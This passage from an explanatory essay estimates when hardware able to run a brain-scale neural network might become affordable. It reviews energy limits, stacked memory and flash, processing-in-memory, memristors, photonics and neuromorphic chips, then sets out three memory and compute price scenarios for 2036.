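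They drew random values from the plausible range for each quantity and obtained a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision. A 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. If efficiency doubles every two years, chips would reach that limit around 2038. The limit could be roughly five times lower or higher, which would move the date to 2033 or 2043.

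At the central limit, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would take 3.4 watts, much less than the brain uses. But the estimate covers the wires around the arithmetic units and not the longer trips to separate memory. Ho and colleagues put today's cost of reading DRAM at about 5 picojoules per bit, so reading 100 terabytes every second would take

10^14 bytes × 8 bits × 5 picojoules = 4,000 watts

That is more than twice the power a standard American outlet can supply. More efficient arithmetic would not reduce it, so most candidate technologies are designed to shorten the distance between memory and processor. The limit doesn't apply to several of them, because Ho and colleagues excluded optical, reversible and in-memory computing.

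### Stacked memory and flash

Stacking saves energy because data travel a fraction of a millimetre through a chip instead of several centimetres across a circuit board. The face of a chip also has room for many more connections than its edge. HBM already stacks memory chips, and the next step is to add the processor to the stack. Ma and Patterson describe a version with arithmetic circuits in the bottom layer of an HBM stack. This design has the same bandwidth as ordinary HBM but uses a third to half the power. A custom design with more vertical connections could also raise the bandwidth.

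The main obstacle is heat, since a stack has less surface area for its volume than the same chips laid side by side. Designers could reduce the heat by running the processor slowly, which has little effect on performance when memory is the bottleneck. They would also need a standard way to connect memory and processors from different companies. Manufacturing yield is another problem, according to Hennessy's slides, because one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack.

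High-bandwidth flash does more for capacity. It stacks the kind of memory found in storage drives, which is much denser than DRAM. The company SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson's approximate figures show what it would take to hold 100 terabytes in different kinds of memory:

| Memory | Units for 100 terabytes | Total reading speed (terabytes per second) | Power (kilowatts) |
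|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 modules, 64 gigabytes | 1,563 | 80 | 19 |
| HBM4 stacks, 48 gigabytes | 2,084 | 3,400 | 83 |
| High-bandwidth flash stacks, 512 gigabytes | 196 | 320 | Under 16 |
| Ordinary flash cards, 4,096 gigabytes | 25 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

High-bandwidth flash would hold a brain's synapses in a tenth as many stacks as HBM and still exceed the brain's 100 terabytes per second. It has to read at least 4,096 bytes at a time, which would be wasteful if a neuron's outgoing synapses were scattered. If a program stored them together, as CerebroSim does, one read could fetch all 1,200 or so. At one spike per neuron per second, the reads would come to

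86 billion × 4,096 bytes ≈ 350 terabytes per second

This is slightly more than 196 stacks can deliver, but the brain's average firing rate may be well below one spike per second. Each read takes several microseconds, which could be fast enough for a simulation with one-millisecond steps.

The more serious drawback is that flash wears out after a limited number of writes. It suits a network whose weights no longer change, such as a fully trained language model. A brain-like network that learned continuously would have to keep recent changes in DRAM and copy them to flash occasionally.

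Ma and Patterson expect flash capacity to keep doubling every three years. If they are right, 20 stacks could hold 100 terabytes in 2036. Price is harder to predict. At Apple's present prices for ordinary storage, 100 terabytes costs $50,000. If the price halved every three years, it would fall to about $5,000 by 2036. Stacked flash would cost more because it is harder to build.

### Computing inside memory

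A DRAM chip consists of many banks, and it can read far more data internally than it can send through its external connections. Processing-in-memory puts a small processor beside each bank to use that internal bandwidth. Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have built such memory. Ma and Patterson credit it with 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for designs that keep the processor on a separate chip nearby.

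They still prefer separate chips for language models in data centres. Factories optimise DRAM production for storage, so processors made the same way are slow and use more power. The processors also take up space that could hold data, and memory with built-in processors would cost more because it would lose the benefits of mass production and competing suppliers. Programs also have to divide their data into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that can be processed with little communication between them.

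A brain would be especially hard to divide in this way. Dividing 100 terabytes into 64-megabyte pieces would give about 1.6 million pieces. With random wiring, nearly every one of a neuron's 1,200 synapses would be in a different piece. Each processor could update its own synapses very efficiently, but each spike would have to reach more than a thousand processors.

Phones are a more promising market for processing-in-memory. They run smaller models for one user and have little energy to spare, so Ma and Patterson think it could work there. If phone makers bought it in large numbers, the price could fall for other uses too, although a phone needs far less memory than a brain-scale machine.

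### Memristors and phase-change devices

A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on its history. Phase-change memristors use a material that heat can switch between an orderly and a disorderly structure, which have different resistances. Intermediate states allow a device to store one of many values, such as the strength, or weight, of a synapse. Applying a voltage across a device produces a current equal to the voltage multiplied by the device's conductance, and currents from many devices add up on a shared wire. An array of memristors therefore multiplies and adds in the same place that it stores the weights.

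In 2026 a team led from Peking University published the phase-change chip whose 478-fold speedup over Nvidia's A100 made headlines. Neuroscience News' *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed* gives results for two kinds of comparison:

- In calculations that combine neural networks with equations describing change over time, the chip ran 4 to 36 times as fast as other specialised chips and used 12 to 25 times less power.
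- In reconstructing the folded surface of the brain from scans, the complete system was 50 to 478 times as fast as the A100. This result combines measurements of the hardware with simulations.

Neither task involves simulating a brain. The "brain speed" in the title refers to finishing a calculation within 10 milliseconds, not to how many neurons or synapses the chip could hold. The chip's computing arrays cover only 0.28 square millimetres. The speedup also depends on a feature of this task. The conductance of phase-change devices drifts slowly after it is set, which normally causes errors, but the team used the drift to help with the calculation. A network that stored knowledge for years would need to prevent or correct the drift.

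The amount of silicon would not rule out a brain-sized array. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 10,000 square nanometres of chip area per transistor. With one memristor per synapse at the same spacing, the area would be

10^14 × 10,000 square nanometres = 1 square metre

or about 1,200 chips the size of an H100. Stacking layers of memristors would reduce the number. But manufacturers would have to make 10^14 analogue devices that behave predictably, and then connect the chips. A fast result from a tiny array is weak evidence that they can do so by 2036.

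### Photonics and mass-produced neuromorphic chips

Photonic links send data as light, which takes less energy per metre than sending it as an electrical signal. They are already in large-scale use. Hennessy's slides list optical connections as an addition to Google's TPU v4, which runs in groups of up to 4,096 chips. The equipment that converts electrical signals to light and back adds cost and uses energy, so the benefit is greatest over longer distances.

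Optical computing multiplies with light, for example by dimming a beam in proportion to a weight. Light is hard to store, so the weights normally stay in electronic memory or in the settings of physical components. A photonic processor could make arithmetic faster, but arithmetic speed is the one measure on which consumer hardware already matches the crude brain model. Photonic links between chips would help more, though they would not make memory cheaper.

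Neuromorphic chips could become much cheaper if a company sold millions of them, but the cost of memory would remain. A brain-sized set of SpiNNaker2 machines would have about 660,000 chips, each with 2 gigabytes of separate DRAM. At $12 per gigabyte, that memory alone would cost

660,000 × 2 × $12 ≈ $16 million

Such a system now costs about 170 million euros, so mass production might cut the price by a factor of ten before memory became the main expense. Chips like Loihi 2 avoid separate memory by storing every synapse in SRAM, but a brain-scale system would need about 900,000 of them, which would cost $9 million even at $10 each. Using far fewer chips would require denser on-chip memory, which is improving slowly.

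### Three scenarios for 2036

These scenarios are the author's own calculations, not published forecasts. They start from August 2026 memory prices, estimate the costs of memory, arithmetic and communication separately, and exclude electricity and software.

In the **low** scenario, data centres keep buying memory as fast as factories can produce it, and a gigabyte costs the same in 2036 as in 2026. Arithmetic and TEPS per dollar double every five years. The past decade was worse for buyers of one common type of memory. Notebookcheck reports that an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost 8.6 times as much in August 2026 as in June 2016.

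In the central scenario, memory returns to its mid-2025 price by the end of 2030, then gets 15% cheaper each year. Arithmetic per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and TEPS per dollar doubles every 2.4 years.

The **high** scenario assumes that memory prices return to their mid-2025 level by the end of 2028, then fall 36% a year, their average rate from 1957 to 2018. Arithmetic per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years, the rate AI Impacts assumed in 2015.

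| In 2036 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of memory per gigabyte | $12 | $1.06 | $0.08 |
| Price of 100 terabytes | $1.2 million | $106,000 | $7,900 |
| Memory that $1,000 buys | 84 gigabytes | 940 gigabytes | 12.6 terabytes |
| Arithmetic for $6,599 (trillion FLOP/s) | 420 | 1,700 | 6,200 |
| Price of hardware for 10^14 TEPS | $13 million | $2.9 million | $160,000 |

A $1,000 brain-scale computer does not arrive in any of the three scenarios. In the high scenario, a $1 million project could easily afford the memory and communication needed. In the central scenario, it could afford the memory but only about a third of the communication, and in the low scenario it could afford neither.

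The high scenario requires memory prices to fall more than twice as fast as they have since 2010. Stacked flash might make memory similarly cheap for networks that rarely change, but only if it reaches volume production and costs little more than ordinary flash. The central scenario depends on the memory shortage ending around 2030, which the head of SK Hynix doubts.

The estimated communication prices may be too high because they come from machines that spread a network over thousands of processors. On Graph500's November 2025 list, a single computer in Haifa reached 1,679 billion TEPS on 76 watts, using a network four times as large as the one the Hunan machine used to set its efficiency record. About 60 such computers would match 10^14 TEPS if each could hold its share of a brain-sized network and exchange signals with the others quickly enough. Denser memory would make that easier, so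 cheaper memory could also lower the price of communication.

Consumers could afford a less detailed network much sooner. A network with one bit per synapse and a tenth as many synapses as a brain would need 1.25 terabytes of memory, which would cost about $15,000 in the low scenario, $1,300 in the central one and $100 in the high one.
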